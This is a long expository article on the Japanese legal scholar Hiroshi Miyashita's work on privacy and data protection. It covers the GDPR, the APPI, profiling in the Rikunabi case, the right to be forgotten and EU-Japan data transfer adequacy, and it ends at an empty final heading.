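# Hiroshi Miyashita on privacy law and the regulation of AI in the EU and Japan

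## Miyashita's career and the laws he writes about

Hiroshi Miyashita (宮下紘) is a Japanese scholar of privacy, data protection and constitutional law. He is a professor in the Faculty of Policy Studies at Chuo University, a private university in Tokyo. The university's *Teaching Staff 2026* (2026) lists his field as public law. For almost twenty years he has compared how Japan, the European Union and the United States protect personal information, and since about 2022 he has also written on artificial intelligence.

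Much of that work contrasts the legal systems of the EU and Japan. The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right and enforces it with heavy fines. Japan also has a data protection statute, but its authorities rely more on guidance and on companies' willingness to follow it.

### The GDPR, the APPI and the Japanese regulator

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's binding law on personal data. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, the EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive, which each member state had to turn into national law, so the rules differed from country to country. As a regulation, the GDPR binds businesses and public bodies directly. It requires a legal ground for every use of personal data and gives people rights to see, correct and in some cases erase the data others hold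 about them.

In the month the GDPR took effect, the Japan Institute for Overseas Investment (JOI, 2018) told its readers that the law can also bind businesses outside the EU, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A firm in Osaka comes under it if, for example, it sells to people in the EU or tracks their behaviour there.

Japan's main data protection law is the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed in 2003. It requires businesses to specify why they collect personal information, keep it secure and, with exceptions, get consent before giving it to someone else. The government reviews the act roughly every three years. The latest amendment became Act No. 56 of 2026 on 17 July, according to Watanabe 渡邉 (2026), a law firm's newsletter titled *個人情報保護法ニュースNo22 令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布*.

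The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) enforces the APPI. It dates from 2016, and before that each ministry supervised the industries in its charge. The PPC can demand reports, inspect premises, give advice, recommend changes and issue orders, and a company that disobeys an order commits an offence. It also plays a large part in writing the law it enforces. The reform plan that preceded the 2026 amendment was its own paper, *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (個人情報保護委員会, 2026).

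Lawyers use the term "hard law" for binding rules backed by legal sanctions, such as the GDPR and the APPI. "Soft law" refers to guidelines and principles that carry no legal penalty by themselves, though a company that ignores them may lose customers or the goodwill of a ministry.

The line between hard and soft law is not always clear. The PPC publishes guidelines on the APPI, and if a business fails to do something the guidelines state it "must" do, the commission may treat the failure as a breach of the act itself. It will not do so if the guidelines only call the practice desirable. A statute can also work much like soft law. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no penalties and, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for practitioners, mainly sets out basic policies. More than a year after the act was passed, Science Portal's *Recognizing the risks of entrusting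 our lives to AI* (2026) still described Japan as having no laws that comprehensively regulate the development and use of AI.

### From the Cabinet Office to Chuo

Miyashita came to law more or less by accident. He told prospective students, in Chuo University's *インターネットと個人の関係が起こす法的問題を扱う「新領域法学」*, that he had been better at science at school. He completed his doctorate in law at Hitotsubashi University in March 2007, according to *MIYASHITA Hiroshi*, his entry in Chuo University's database of researchers.

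His early papers, from 2004 on, were mostly about the American state action doctrine, under which constitutional rights bind the government but, with a few exceptions, not private persons or companies. The doctrine matters for privacy because companies hold much of the personal information that people worry about. His first article on the constitutional status of privacy came out in November 2005.

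In 2007 he joined the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across ministries. He worked in its Office of Personal Information Protection and, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Hiroshi Miyashita*, represented Japan at meetings of the OECD, the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC, the region's privacy authorities and the world's privacy commissioners.

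He says the job taught him that a theory has to be workable in practice. His example is the right that scholars said people had to have unwelcome personal information about them removed from the internet. The Supreme Court had never ruled on the point, and the APPI at the time referred only to a "request" for deletion, so officials did not know how to decide actual cases. He now teaches with this lesson in mind. One of his models is Louis Brandeis, the American lawyer who in 1908 won a case on women's working hours with more than a hundred pages of statistics and two pages of legal argument.

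The later dates are mostly easy to establish. Chuo's profile lists him as associate professor of law at Surugadai University in 2011, visiting fellow at Harvard Law School in 2012 and associate professor at Chuo from April 2013. The 2011 date may mark a promotion rather than his arrival at Surugadai, since the university's law journal was already publishing his reviews of US Supreme Court decisions in February 2010.

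Miyashita did research in Belgium at the Brussels Privacy Hub of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and at CRIDS, a centre for information law at the University of Namur. Privacy Conference 2018's *Hiroshi Miyashita* mentions both stays, so they date from 2018 or earlier, but neither that biography nor the IAPP's gives exact dates. NII's *Miyashita Hiroshi*, the record of his public research grants kept by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, lists him as associate professor up to 2020 and as professor from 2021. The IAPP's page gives both titles at once, evidently because someone updated the heading but not the text.

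Miyashita continued his international work after he left government. In October 2015 he spoke in Amsterdam at the 37th world conference of privacy commissioners, on a project to build "bridges" between different privacy systems. He was the only researcher from Asia to present there, according to a later edition of his Chuo University profile, *インターネットが起こす法的問題を扱う新たな法学のフロンティア* (2020). In May 2017 he explained Japan's data protection law at UN headquarters, as he reports in *Legal regime on cross-border data transfer and privacy protection*.

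This career prepared him to compare Japan and Europe. He has seen how Japanese officials interpret their own statute when its text doesn't settle a question, and he met with foreign regulators as a delegate. He then studied European law in Brussels and Namur. His time at Harvard gave him a third point of reference, which is useful because American law often differs from both. He says he looks at EU law "from outside" and adds a comparison with American law.

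This advantage is limited because he worked in government before the PPC existed, so his first-hand knowledge is of the older system, which was divided among ministries. In the first edition of the Chuo profile, he complained that Japan was nearly thirty years behind in privacy legislation, and he saw the lack of any office to receive the public's complaints as a symbol of this. The later edition puts the same remarks in the past tense. He also knows the European system as a visiting scholar rather than as someone who has enforced the GDPR.

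### What he has published

The IAPP credits him with five books on data privacy and more than a hundred articles. Between August 2013 and January 2016 he also wrote thirty short columns for the legal magazine *時の法令*, on topics such as the sale of data from Suica rail cards, face recognition cameras at Osaka Station, drones, and whether Ebola patients have privacy. His main works appear below, arranged by subject.

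- *プライバシー権の復権* (Restoring the Right to Privacy, 2015): a monograph on the clash between liberty and dignity as foundations of privacy.
- *事例で学ぶプライバシー* (Learning Privacy from Cases, 2016): a short introduction through examples.
- *ビッグデータの支配とプライバシー危機* (The Rule of Big Data and the Privacy Crisis, 2017): a paperback for general readers.
- *プライバシーという権利* (The Right of Privacy, Iwanami Shoten, February 2021): on why the law should protect personal information at all.
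- "忘れられる権利" (The Right to Be Forgotten, 2017): one of a long series of articles on the removal of old information from the internet.
- *EU General Data Protection Regulation* (in Japanese, May 2018): a book on the GDPR, out in the month the law began to apply.
- "GDPRの裁判例と執行例" (2020): on court rulings and enforcement under the GDPR.
- "The Evolving Concept of Data Privacy in Japanese Law" (2011): an early account of Japanese law for readers abroad.
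- "A tale of two privacies" (2016): on hard power and soft power in Japanese privacy enforcement.
- "EU-Japan mutual adequacy decision" (2020): on the arrangement that lets personal data flow between the two.
- "Human-centric Data Protection Laws and Policies" (2021): on what other countries might learn from Japan.
- "Digital Constitutionalism in Asia" (2024): a joint chapter in an Oxford handbook.
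- "AIとプライバシー" (AI and Privacy, 2025): a chapter on where the EU AI Act and the GDPR meet.

Chuo's database lists him as sole author of both the 2018 book on the GDPR and the 2021 Iwanami book, so either can be used as evidence of his own views. He often explains Europe or America in the works he lists in Japanese, and usually explains Japan in those in English. In 2022 he also translated into Japanese the digital economy chapter of *The Brussels Effect*, Anu Bradford's book on how EU rules come to govern markets elsewhere.

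### Recent grants and the turn to AI

KAKEN, the database of projects funded by Japan's main research grant programme, lists seven public research grants under Miyashita's name, and he led five of them. With this funding, he began in 2014 with the theory of privacy as a right of personality, went on to data transfers and the conflict between American and European ideas, and from 2020 studied people's interest in being forgotten.

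His latest grant as leader ran from April 2023 to March 2026, with a budget of ¥3.12 million, and dealt with freedom of expression and privacy on the internet. In the plan listed on KAKEN, he describes American law as involving two parties, the state and the individual, and German law as involving three, because it places an intermediary such as a social network between them. The intermediary is difficult for constitutional law because it may be a speaker with rights of its own and may also act as a private censor of other people's speech. Miyashita planned to use the comparison to re-examine how Japanese courts weigh expression against privacy. He had addressed a similar question in his first papers, about what a constitution can demand of private companies.

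The grant's keywords include AI law and "digital constitutionalism," the study of how constitutional rights and limits on power should apply to platforms and algorithms. In his first-year report, Miyashita wrote that generative AI had brought new problems of false information online, and that he had been studying the EU's draft AI rules and UNESCO's guidelines for platforms. He admitted that his work on the German law on social networks was still limited.

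Miyashita is one of three co-investigators on a larger project about emotional AI at work, meaning systems that try to infer what employees feel from signals such as the face or voice. Peter Mantello of Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University leads the project, which runs from September 2023 to March 2027 with ¥20.93 million in funding, according to KAKEN. The German partner, the Aachen research centre c:o/re (2024), describes the aim as comparing attitudes in Japan and Germany. Miyashita also belongs to a team led from Hosei University that is studying the legal concept of dignity until 2028.

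"Emotional AI in Cities" (2022) has eleven authors, and a December 2024 piece for *The Psychologist*, on emotional AI and neurotechnology as a new kind of line manager, has five, so neither shows what Miyashita himself would say on a disputed point. He alone wrote the 2025 chapter on AI and privacy and the posts on his recently opened website. On the site, he lists among his current themes whether AI can read a person's mind and whether neurotechnology can decode thought.

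His newest statement on AI is a post of 25 May 2026, the GDPR's anniversary, in *研究*, the research feed of that site (Miyashita, 2026). It is about the place of the human being in EU digital law, including the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. He first presented the argument on 19 November 2025 at a seminar with French colleagues, and he says a full paper will follow. He describes the paper as a study of the role EU statutes and judgments already give to human control, rather than an account of how things ought to be.

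## Privacy as a right, and the case of profiling

Miyashita's 2026 post on human control continues an argument he began in 2005, when he asked why a constitution should protect privacy at all. His answer involves four distinct ideas.

### Liberty, dignity, control and data protection

The contrast between liberty and dignity comes from James Whitman, an American comparative lawyer whom Miyashita quotes in *Changing Privacy and Data Protection in Japan* (2009). In Whitman's account, Americans mainly fear the police and other officials. Privacy as liberty is a right to keep the state out, and its leading cases concern a ban on contraceptives and a police wiretap. Europeans revolted for centuries against the privileges of rank, so they care more about respect. Privacy as dignity protects a person's standing with others, which a newspaper or a company can injure as easily as a government can.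 In his interview with Chuo University, Miyashita adds that the Nazis misused personal information to persecute Jews.

Control over one's own information describes what the right to privacy lets people do, while liberty and dignity are reasons for having that right. The American scholar Alan Westin gave the idea of control its classic form in 1967. Satō Kōji (佐藤幸治) brought it into Japanese law, basing it on Article 13 of the constitution, which covers the pursuit of happiness. Murakami 村上康二郎 (2023), in *情報プライバシー権の類型化に向けた一考察*, still calls it the prevailing theory, but says that more and more scholars criticise it.

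Data protection is a set of duties on whoever holds the data. A shop has to keep a customer's address secure even if the customer wouldn't mind others knowing it. Miyashita explains in *プライバシー・個人情報保護の新世代* (2011) that privacy is subjective, and that lawmakers used the category of "personal information" to give the law something objective to protect. He adds that even this category has become hard to apply to data such as access logs and IP addresses.

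Privacy and data protection overlap in practice. In 2003 Japan's Supreme Court considered a case in which a university had passed on students' names, addresses, telephone numbers and student numbers without permission. The court treated even this simple information as legally protected privacy, because the students could reasonably expect the university to manage it properly.

### From a right against the state to a right of personality

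Miyashita first tried to explain privacy as a constitutional right in *プライヴァシーという憲法上の権利の論理* (2005). When Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a "right to be let alone" in 1890, they were thinking of lawsuits between private parties. Later theorists disagreed about whether privacy serves the individual or the community's rules of decent behaviour. Miyashita objected that both camps had left out the state, the body a constitution binds.

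He took much of his own answer from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel argued that keeping sex, religion and personal taste out of politics lets people live as they like and keeps public debate on matters that politics has to settle. His example was the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, which distracted the public from the business before Congress. Miyashita concluded that privacy serves both self-realisation and self-government. Lawyers often give similar reasons for the special status of free expression, so he thought privacy deserved comparable weight.

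This theory depends on a workable line between public and private, and six years later Miyashita himself wrote that the line had collapsed. Google's Street View had photographed people's homes from public roads and put the pictures online, and it was no longer clear when information counted as private. In the 2011 article he still defends privacy by appealing to self-realisation and self-government, but he can no longer derive them from that line.

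In between, Miyashita wrote the 2009 article for American lawyers on what privacy means in Japan. He argues that Japanese people used to see privacy as a kind of selfishness, and cites the motto *messhi-hōkō*, which praises those who sacrifice private interests for the public. When a Japanese company leaks data, he says, people feel that the leak has damaged their relationship with the company rather than their control over the information. In April 2009, for example, Mitsubishi UFJ Securities leaked the details of about 50,000 customers. It apologised in five newspapers and offered each customer ¥10,000 without a court order.

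This is thin evidence of a national culture, since a company might pay ¥10,000 per person because lawsuits would cost more. The official figures in the same article fit Miyashita's account better. Businesses reported 848 leaks in the 2007 fiscal year, and ministries issued no recommendations or orders in response, so fear of the regulator can hardly explain the apologies. In 2009 Miyashita asked his readers to tolerate such differences between cultures, but by the first Chuo interview he was less content with Japan's privacy culture. He complained that privacy there had become a matter of etiquette, and that people were hardly aware of having a legal right that someone could violate.

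In a 2018 report to his university, *Study on the Information Privacy in the US*, Miyashita describes the first two chapters of his 2015 book on liberty and dignity. The first covers Brandeis's right to privacy, and the second covers American theories based on freedom from government. NII lists this book and the 2017 paperback on big data as products of his 2014 grant on the right of personality. This right protects a person's ability to develop as an individual, which is closer to European dignity than to American liberty.

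He does not simply side with Europe, though. In *Theory and Policy of Information Privacy Right* (2020), which sums up three years of research, he reported that America and Europe were coming to agree on a principle for artificial intelligence and biometric identification, that the human being is the subject and data the object, and that the law should rule out the reverse. This "human-centred" principle best summarises what he defends. He leaves its basis in Japanese law open. On his website he is still examining how "respect" for individuals in Article 13 of the constitution differs from "dignity" in Article 24, and whether they can support a right to privacy.

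### The harm in profiling

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to infer or predict things about a person, and it works on ordinary data that hardly anyone would call secret. *Between Human Beings and Data* (2018) opens with Miyashita's list of daily activities that leave data behind, such as using a rail card, reading the news on a phone, liking a friend's photograph or looking for a restaurant.

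Miyashita explained in 2011 why profiling matters for privacy. Analysts now study records instead of watching people, so they can pick out a terrorism suspect or a likely customer without meeting them. They do this by combining facts that reveal little separately. In an example Miyashita takes from the American scholar Daniel Solove, a shopper may keep a credit card number safe, but the purchases made with the card still show what sort of person they are. People usually do not know that this is happening, so they cannot object. DNA is an extreme case because it identifies people decisively and almost nobody can read their own.

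Older privacy law is poorly suited to this. In 1960 William Prosser sorted about 300 American cases into four wrongs: intruding on someone's seclusion, publishing private facts, putting a person in a false light, and using their name or likeness. Solove objects, in an argument Miyashita sets out at length, that all four assume a single wrongdoer and a separate injury. In the data trade, many firms each do something small, and the harm comes from their combined actions.

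Japanese courts had a similar difficulty. In March 2011 a woman lost a case in the Fukuoka District Court over a Street View picture of the washing on her balcony. The court reasoned that passers-by could have seen the washing and that the picture was not especially sharp. Miyashita remarks that the judges had to rule on one image at a time, and that kind of examination cannot assess a service that photographs every street.

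Profiling, then, threatens a person's freedom to develop and to act without holding back. The 2011 article contains no evidence of how much people actually hold back, and Miyashita says it does little more than introduce other scholars' arguments. He also grants that profiling is useful. Targeted advertising may help people choose when they face too many products, and linked medical records allow consistent treatment at different hospitals, though an insurer might use the same records to refuse someone cover.

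In the Chuo interviews, Miyashita extends the argument to politics. He says recommendations based on search histories can sharpen people's tastes until they no longer listen to opposing views, and he worries that the more the internet caters to the private person, the more it weakens the public sphere. This returns to his 2005 concern with self-government, but here a company causes the harm.

### The problem with consent

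Miyashita had already argued in 2011, drawing on the American scholar Paul Schwartz, that asking for people's consent does not give them real control over their data, which makes it a doubtful remedy for profiling. Users know far less than companies about what happens to their data, and most agree to privacy policies without reading them. Companies then use that agreement to justify collecting the data, so the appeal to free choice becomes a trap. Refusing doesn't solve the problem either, because others may treat someone who withholds information as having something to hide. Miyashita concludes that people have ended up under the control of databases they were supposed to control.

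Other Japanese scholars have tried to repair or replace the theory. Saitō 斉藤邦史 (2019), in *プライバシーにおける「自律」と「信頼」*, points out that the original version separated information that touches a person's moral autonomy from external facts about them. He treats control as a means of preventing harm, and would protect the external facts through a duty of trust. Profiling makes his proposal more pressing because it infers intimate facts from external ones. Otonashi 音無知展, in the Kyoto University thesis *プライバシー権の再構成*, goes further and would replace the right to control one's data with a right to have it handled properly.

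In his 2011 article, Miyashita partly answers those who would rely on the design of information systems. He welcomes "privacy by design", which means building safeguards into a system from the start, but he insists that institutions and systems exist only where there is a right behind them. He thinks the important question is why privacy should be a right at all, which is the subject of his 2021 book. He also doubts that legislatures should settle the content of such a basic right by majority vote.

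This explains why he wants to keep a right, but a company still needs to know what it may do with the data. Otonashi's "proper handling" at least describes a duty, though someone must still decide what is proper. The human-centred principle needs similar detail, and Miyashita finds some of it in the GDPR. Article 22 applies when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and it lets that person ask for human intervention. In *GDPR誕生日* (2026) he supports such rules with Hannah Arendt's account of action, in which people cannot undo or fully predict the results of their actions and so rely on forgiveness and promises. Both require someone who can bear responsibility, and he argues that an AI system cannot.

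### The Rikunabi affair

In August 2019 it came out that Rikunabi, one of Japan's main job sites for students, had been selling employers predictions of which applicants would turn down an offer. Most Japanese students look for work on a common timetable before they graduate, and a site like Rikunabi is hard to avoid. Kudo, Arai and Ema (2020) argue in *Ethical Issues Regarding the Use of AI Profiling Services for Recruiting* that the risks of such services depend on a country's hiring customs, and they treat the affair as a breach of the students' trust.

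The site's operator, Recruit Career, called the service "DMP Follow". It compared a student's browsing on Rikunabi with that of the previous year's applicants to the same employer and calculated a score for how likely the student was to decline. Students revealed nothing confidential by looking at a rival company's page, but the score gave the employer an estimate of a choice they had not disclosed and perhaps had not yet made.

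Miyashita discussed the case that November at the Council of Europe, in slides titled *Convention 108+* (2019). He presents it as an example of AI data processing and takes these figures from the company's announcement of 26 August:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Users of Rikunabi 2020, the site for students graduating in 2020 | about 820,000 |
| People scored | 74,878 |
| of whom Rikunabi 2020 users | 62,548 |
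| of whom Rikunabi 2019 users | 12,330 |
| Rikunabi 2020 users whose consent the company failed to obtain | 7,983 |
| Companies under contract | 38 |
| Companies that received scores | 34 |

The clients on his slide include Toyota, Honda, NTT and Mitsubishi Electric.

The PPC issued the first formal recommendation in its history on the day of that announcement. It found that Recruit Career had given the 7,983 students' data to third parties without consent and had not managed the data properly. It issued a second recommendation, on the design of the service, on 4 December, after Miyashita's talk. Recruit Career had argued that an earlier version of the service needed no consent because the company could not itself identify the students, although it knew that the employers receiving the scores could. The PPC called this an evasion of the law's purpose, and the 2020 amendment of the APPI closed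 the loophole.

The 7,983 were about one in eight of the Rikunabi 2020 users with scores. Recruit Career treated the other 54,565 as people who had agreed or whose agreement it did not need. If privacy is understood as control, it matters a great deal whether those students really consented, and students who need the site to find a job cannot easily refuse. Under Miyashita's principle, the scoring would be suspect even with perfect consent forms, because it substitutes a prediction from data for what the applicant has to say. This conclusion is an application of his theory and does not appear on the slide with the figures.

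Hiromitsu Takagi (高木浩光), a Japanese information security researcher, thinks data protection law exists to prevent unfair decisions about people based on their data, and that protecting privacy as such is a separate matter. His view fits the Rikunabi case well, because the danger to the students was that an employer would treat them worse because of a score based on other people's past behaviour. Recruit Career said that its clients had promised not to use the scores to accept or reject applicants, which suggests that it saw the same danger.

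Takagi's view also gives regulators a more definite question than Miyashita's, namely whether the data are a fair basis for the decision. Some of Miyashita's examples support Takagi's view, such as the insurer that refuses someone because of their genes. The two views differ when no one makes a decision about the person. The woman in Fukuoka had no application pending, so any wrong she suffered was to her privacy.

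The right to human intervention might not have helped the students much, since human recruiters received the scores and made the offers. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies on it heavily.

### The right to be forgotten

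Miyashita defines the right to be forgotten as a right to have personal information deleted after a certain time and to stop it from spreading. Like profiling, the right concerns facts that are not secret. In the case that made the right famous, a Spanish man objected that a Google search for his name led to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his home. The notices were true, and the newspaper had published them lawfully.

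In May 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the man. It held that a search engine is responsible for the personal data in its results and must, on request, remove links that are inadequate, irrelevant or out of date. The exception is when the public has a strong interest in the links, for instance because the person has a role in public life. The applicant does not have to prove harm. The newspaper could keep its page, and Miyashita asks his students why the court drew the line there. The court reasoned in part that a search by name gathers scattered facts into a profile of a person, which no single article does.

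For Miyashita, the dispute shows how much Europe and America differ. Google replied that the information was true and that removing it would violate the public's right to know. When Miyashita took students to Harvard, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain told them that the right to be forgotten could discourage free expression and that they should remember what the internet had given them. The objection is serious because a private company decides most requests and the author of the page may never get a chance to respond. Google at first removed links only within the EU. In 2019 the Court of Justice confirmed that EU law does not require removal worldwide.

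Japanese courts had protected a similar interest before Google existed. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled for a man whose criminal record had appeared in a non-fiction book some twelve years after his conviction, by which time he had built a new life. Miyashita reads the judgment as a hint that the law protects an interest in being forgotten. But in January 2017 the same court refused to make Google remove reports of a man's arrest for paying for sex with a minor. It did not use the phrase "right to be forgotten", and it said search results are partly the search company's own expression. It held that a court should order removal only if the person's interest in privacy clearly outweighs the reasons for showing the result.

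In June 2022 the court ordered Twitter to delete posts about a man's 2012 arrest for trespass. It dropped the requirement that the interest in privacy "clearly" outweigh the interest in publication, and weighed the two directly. Miyashita published a commentary on the case the next year. He also studied the "bankrupts' map", a website that took the names and addresses of bankrupt people from the official gazette and placed them on a map. Each entry was already public, but people could not use the gazette to look up which of their neighbours had gone bankrupt.

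Miyashita's modest conclusion in *Oblivion and Privacy Protection in Comparative Law* (2023) is that courts can consider the interest in being forgotten within the tests they already use. This also partly answers Zittrain's objection, since judges who weigh that interest case by case can still rule for free expression, as they did in 2017.

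## Data transfers between the EU and Japan, and Japan's data protection law

The GDPR restricts the export of personal data from the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Miyashita has written about Japan's efforts to meet the European conditions for such transfers since at least 2015, when he reported on the amendment of the APPI for the newsletter *Privacy Laws & Business*. He gives a fuller analysis in "The impact of the GDPR in Japan", a chapter in *National Adaptations of the GDPR*, edited by McCullagh, Tambou and Bourton (2019).

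### How the two sides recognised each other

A European company that sends personal data abroad normally has to arrange protection for it. Most use standard contractual clauses, a ready-made contract in which the recipient promises to follow European rules. The European Commission can make these arrangements unnecessary for a whole country by adopting an adequacy decision under Article 45 of the GDPR.

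The country's law must give protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 in a case about Facebook's transfers to America, but it does not have to match the GDPR word for word. The Commission examines the country's data protection rules, the independence of its regulator, the remedies open to individuals and the access that police and intelligence services have to the data. It publishes a draft decision, then the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives an opinion. Representatives of the member states vote before the Commission adopts the decision.

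Japan gained a similar power through the 2015 amendment of the APPI. 沢崎, 中崎 and 西山 (2019) explain in *日EU間の相互の円滑な個人データ移転を図る枠組みの発効* that a Japanese business needs a person's consent to send their data to someone abroad, unless the recipient keeps to equivalent standards or the PPC has recognised the recipient's country. The PPC's criteria for recognition include equivalent legislation, an independent regulator and whether recognition will help create new industries. Article 45 has no such economic criterion.

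The two sides adopted their decisions on the same day, 23 January 2019. The PPC recognised all 31 countries then in the European Economic Area. Horibe 堀部政男, the former chair of the PPC, stresses in *日EU間の十分性相互認定と地球規模の自由な個人データ流通論* that each decision was the first under the law that governed it, and that no earlier adequacy decision had been mutual. In an article published by the business federation Keidanren (2019), the PPC credited strong support from Japanese business with persuading the EU to accept a mutual arrangement.

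### One customer's record

The Commission did not think the APPI was enough by itself, so the PPC wrote the Supplementary Rules, which Japanese businesses must follow when they handle data transferred under the adequacy decision.

Suppose a shoe shop in Lyon sends a customer's record to a firm in Osaka that will run its loyalty scheme. The record contains her name, address and purchases, and shows that she gets a discount as a member of a trade union. Before sending it, the shop must comply with the GDPR in full, so it needs a legal ground for sharing the record and a stronger one for sharing the union membership. The adequacy decision only means that the shop doesn't need an additional contract with the firm for the transfer.

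In Osaka, the APPI and the Supplementary Rules apply. The firm must confirm and record the purpose for which it received the data. It must also treat the customer's union membership as sensitive personal information, although the APPI's own list omits union membership, sex life and sexual orientation. The customer can ask to see her record even if the firm plans to delete it within six months, a right the APPI did not give Japanese customers in 2019.

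If the firm then wants to send the record to an analytics company in the United States, it needs the customer's informed consent or a contract that binds the American company to equivalent protection. Certification under APEC's privacy scheme would be enough for a Japanese customer's record but not for hers. If the firm wants to treat her data as anonymous, it has to make sure that nobody can ever reverse the anonymization, which is also a stricter requirement than the APPI's.

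If the Osaka firm instead sold shoes to her directly through a website for French customers, the GDPR itself would apply to the firm, with or without an adequacy decision.

Miyashita questions whether a company can keep European and Japanese records apart in this way. His example is information about a person's sexual orientation, which is sensitive if it comes from the EU but may not be if the company collects it in Japan. JOI (2020) reported that Japanese firms sometimes continued to use standard contractual clauses instead of relying on the decision, perhaps because they needed the clauses for other countries anyway.

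### What Japan gained and what its law lacked

Adequacy let Japanese companies receive data from European branches and customers without extra paperwork. Miyashita's 2019 chapter also shows how much the prospect of adequacy had already changed the APPI. In May 2015 a government official told the Diet that Japan first had to settle five matters, all of which the 2015 amendment dealt with: an independent regulator, sensitive data, the exemption for small businesses, transfers abroad and people's rights over their data.

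The amendment also responded to scandals in Japan. In 2013 it came out that a railway company had sold an analytics firm data on 43 million people, without their names but including travel card records. The next year, about 35 million records leaked from the education company Benesse and passed through data brokers. The amendment created a category of anonymised data that businesses could share. It also required businesses to record where personal data came from and where it went, and to keep those records, in principle, for three years.

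At first, the new regulator, the PPC, supervised only the private sector, while the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications remained responsible for most data held by public bodies.

Miyashita was also unsure whether courts would uphold the Supplementary Rules, because the PPC had made them without the Diet's involvement. He cites Graham Greenleaf, an Australian specialist in Asian privacy law, who had raised the same problem. The Commission says the rules are binding and that both the PPC and Japanese courts can enforce them.

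Miyashita found that the APPI still lacked several things, even with these rules. The table compares his list with the law after its next two amendments, which the Diet passed in 2020 and 2021.

| Missing in 2019, according to Miyashita | After the 2020 and 2021 amendments |
|---|---|
| Duty to report data breaches | Compulsory for serious breaches |
| Large, enforceable fines | Maximum for companies raised from ¥500,000 to ¥100 million |
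| Definition and withdrawal of consent | Informed consent required for transfers abroad, but no general definition |
| Right to move one's data to another service | Right to an electronic copy only |
| Rules on profiling | No specific rules |
| Data protection officers | Not compulsory |

A search found no commentary by Miyashita on these two amendments, but in 2019 he wrote that he expected the Supplementary Rules to become part of the APPI over time. The European Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision for Japan* (2023) confirms that this happened to the rule on short-lived data and the conditions of informed consent to transfers abroad, which now protect everyone. The separate treatment of sexual orientation and union membership remained, so his objection to double standards still applies.

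He also expected the next amendments to address most of the concerns the EDPB and the European Parliament had raised, which was too optimistic. The Parliament had objected that Japan had no rules on profiling and that its definition of personal data might not cover information that singles a person out without naming them. In 2015 an official had told the Diet that IP addresses and device numbers were basically not personal information. After the Rikunabi affair, the Diet closed one loophole for such data but did not adopt the European definition.

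The 2020 amendment also created a new difference. It introduced "pseudonymised" information, which no longer identifies a person unless combined with other information, and relaxed the rules for its use within a company. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023) reports that the PPC agreed to a further Supplementary Rule in response. Under this rule, companies may use pseudonymised data from the EU only for statistics and may not base decisions about individuals on the results.

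### Guidance instead of fines

The higher fines took effect in December 2020, according to Eurobiz Japan's *you [should] have a sound process in place*. At the exchange rate Miyashita used, the new maximum was about €800,000, well below the GDPR's maximum of at least €20 million. The PPC could not impose a fine itself. Even when a company disobeyed an order, a prosecutor had to bring charges.

Miyashita has defended a system with weak penalties. *Cooperative Data Privacy* (Wang, 2020, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) quotes two of Miyashita's earlier papers. In 2011 he wrote that Japanese businesses fear losing public trust much more than a fine. In 2016 he called this pressure "soft power", as opposed to the "hard power" of punishment, and said it had been working well in Japan. But he also thought that enforcement might be more effective with both, so his criticism of the fines in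 2019 was consistent with his earlier view.

Wang presents the Japanese approach as a model for other countries. Companies regularly consult the PPC and regard it as a partner, and the PPC opened a support desk to advise them in April 2020. Most of the Japanese experts Wang interviewed agreed that reputation matters more than fines, and several mentioned Benesse, which apologised for its leak and offered each customer a ¥500 coupon. But at least some customers wanted more than that, and nearly 1,800 people had brought claims against the company by early 2015. In 2019 the Tokyo High Court awarded ¥2,000 to each claimant in one of the cases.

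Greenleaf and the Japanese scholar Fumio Shimpo have objected that officials and academics make strong claims about compliance in Japan without evidence. Wang's own examples also show that social pressure works less well on foreign companies. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data, the PPC told Facebook to protect personal information better. This was the first time the PPC had applied the APPI to a company abroad. Facebook paid no fine, and Wang doubts that the warning made the company behave as a Japanese one would have.

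Social pressure may also do little to protect the customer in Lyon. A Japanese company fears bad publicity in Japan, where newspapers may not report a breach that affects only people in France. Formal enforcement therefore matters more for her, but the Commission found very little of it in its first review. The PPC had received no complaints about the Supplementary Rules and had opened no investigations of its own. In general, it had used guidance and advice more than binding orders.

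The lack of complaints could mean that companies follow the rules, as Miyashita's account would predict, or that Europeans don't know where to complain. The PPC's web page listed its inquiry line as available only in Japanese, although staff could in principle help in English. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without random checks, which the PPC said it was considering and the Commission encouraged it to carry out.

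Future of Privacy Forum's *A New Era for Japanese Data Protection* predicted stricter enforcement after a controversy over LINE, Japan's most popular messaging app, because engineers in China had been able to access its users' data. The review does not show that enforcement had become stricter by 2023, at least for data from the EU.

### Government access to company data

In December 2018 the European Parliament also asked for more information about mass surveillance in Japan and about companies that voluntarily give customer data to the authorities. Japanese investigators can ask a company for such data without a warrant, and the company may choose to provide it. Miyashita points to a newspaper report of 3 January 2019 that prosecutors had a list of about 290 companies that provided data this way.

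The Commission adopted its decision less than three weeks later. It relied on written assurances from the Japanese government that the police and security services would use the data only where necessary and proportionate. Japan also set up a complaints procedure for Europeans under the PPC. Miyashita notes that the Commission can suspend or repeal the decision if Japan breaks these commitments.

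The 2021 amendment strengthened oversight by merging the separate laws for companies and public bodies and putting the PPC in charge of both, but it did not end voluntary disclosure. Voluntary disclosure is probably the weakest point of the EU-Japan arrangement if someone challenges it in court, because the Court of Justice struck down two successive EU-US data transfer arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely over government access to data.

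### Convergence or imitation

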